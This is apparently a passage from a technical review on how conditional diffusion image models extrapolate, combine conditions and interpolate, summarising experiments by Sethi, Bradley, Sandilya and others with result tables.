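| Condition | Training values | Unseen values in range: network | In range: nearest value | Out of range: network | Out of range: nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 5 to 20 pixels | 97% | about 70% | 52% | 7% |
| Position | square of 36 by 36 pixels | 97% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Angle | 45° to 315° | 100% | 100% | 68% | 11% |
| Number of objects | 2 to 7 | – | – | 53% | 0% |

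The high scores within the range are weak evidence of generalisation. Training positions were 1.16 pixels apart and the test allowed an error of 2 pixels, so returning the nearest training position would always pass. Only the radius test distinguishes the network from this rule. Averaging the training images would pass that test too, because the average of circles with radii 12 and 13 is a circle of radius 12 with a half-bright rim, which is nearly how a computer draws a circle of radius 12.5.

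The lower scores outside the range are more informative. The networks drew circles correctly up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed from 27. Self-guidance in pixel space can't produce a correct circle of radius 24. Extrapolating from radii 19 and 20 to 24 means taking about five times the output for 20 minus four times the output for 19, which gives a circle of radius 20 whose outer rim has five times the normal contrast, and nothing beyond it. The networks must have learned how the edge moves with the condition over a short distance.

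How far a trend continues outside the training range depends on how the condition enters the network. Sethi and colleagues used a learned linear layer by default. When they instead encoded the radius as sine and cosine waves of many frequencies, a common choice, accuracy outside the range fell from 52% to 7%, the same as for the nearest value. The training data were identical, so the network's design determined whether the trend continued. Training on 80,000 images instead of 10,000 made no clear difference.

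The results for angles varied widely between training runs. Of ten networks, four were accurate throughout the missing 90° range and three had errors above 30° near its middle. Each network received the sine and cosine of the angle, so there were training examples on both sides of the missing range, which makes the task closer to filling a wide gap than to extrapolation.

### New combinations of known conditions

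A condition often has several parts, and a new condition can be made entirely of familiar ones. Sethi and colleagues held out some pairings of shape and colour from training. When 75% of the pairings were in the training data, the networks drew all the held-out ones correctly. At a fixed number of images, adding pairings helped consistently, while adding images per pairing did not. In further runs, accuracy on new pairings was near 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours, and 100% when it had appeared in at least six.

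Other combinations were harder. The networks got the shape right in only 10% of new combinations of shape and number of objects, mostly because they drew objects that touched and merged. Moving one condition out of range could also make the networks less accurate on the others. In a network with four conditions, an out-of-range position lowered shape accuracy from 100% to 32%, although the colour stayed correct.

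*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that accuracy on unseen combinations falls as more combinations are missing from training, especially for spatial relations. It points out that earlier successes came from scenes with a single object, where the training data covered the combinations densely.

On CelebA faces, the evidence for new combinations is weaker still. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) generated 100 faces for a combination of three attributes that was absent from training. With a diffusion transformer, the real face most similar to the generated one had the right combination in 27 cases, compared with about 12 expected from guessing among the eight combinations. The generated faces were only slightly worse in quality than those for known combinations (FID of 119 against 110), but they often had the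 wrong attributes.

The clearest success is in generating scenes with more objects than any training image. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained networks on computer-drawn scenes, conditioned on object locations. Each network succeeded at least sometimes up to the number of objects given in the table.

| Objects per training scene | Grid marking every object | List of every object's coordinates | Grid marking one object | Grid marking one object, with enforced locality |
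|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 to 5 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 10 |

The successful network's output at each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby marks in the grid, while the networks that failed also used distant marks. Bradley then redesigned a failing network so that each part of the picture could depend only on nearby conditions. With the same training data, it went from 2 objects to 9. This is strong evidence that locality in the condition causes the generalisation.

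Smoothness in the condition could also contribute if the condition has the right form, such as a grid. Adding the grid for objects A, B and C to the grid for A and D, then subtracting the grid for A alone, gives the grid for all four objects. If each object affects only its own surroundings, combining the velocity fields in the same way gives the correct field for four objects. Lists of coordinates can't be combined this way. The rule also fails when every training scene has one object, because weights that sum to one can't combine grids with one mark into a grid with two. The first two columns of the table fit this account, though Bradley did not test it.

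Text prompts rarely correspond to separate places in a picture. Bradley found little locality in the condition in the pixels of SDXL, a large text-to-image model, but some evidence of it in the network's internal features.

### Interpolating in a learned space

Another way to generate intermediate pictures is to interpolate between compressed versions of pictures instead of between their conditions. In *Contrastive Diffusion Alignment*, Sandilya, Perez and colleagues (2026) took frames from videos of fluid flow, brain activity in mice and facial expressions, and converted each frame into the noise from which a diffusion model would regenerate it. A second network then compressed this noise into a point described by three to eight numbers, with frames from similar conditions placed close together. They drew splines through these points and turned positions along the splines back into images.

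They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio to measure how closely the results matched the real frames. An increase of 6 decibels halves the typical pixel error. Across the datasets, moving in a straight line between the noise of two frames scored 28.2 to 32.4 decibels, while splines in the learned space scored 35.7 to 39.0.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of space, because the splines pass through points computed from the video's own frames. When Sandilya and colleagues predicted held-out stretches of video, the splines still scored 34.5 to 37.2 decibels, so their accuracy does not depend on having the target frames. However, the frames before each stretch still show which flow or face to continue.

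Sandilya and colleagues also report that the learned space gives more control than methods that rely on the condition. One likely reason is that the conditions contain little information about the picture. For the fluid videos, the condition was only the time, although the dataset contained 82 different flows. For the faces, the condition specified the expression but not the person.
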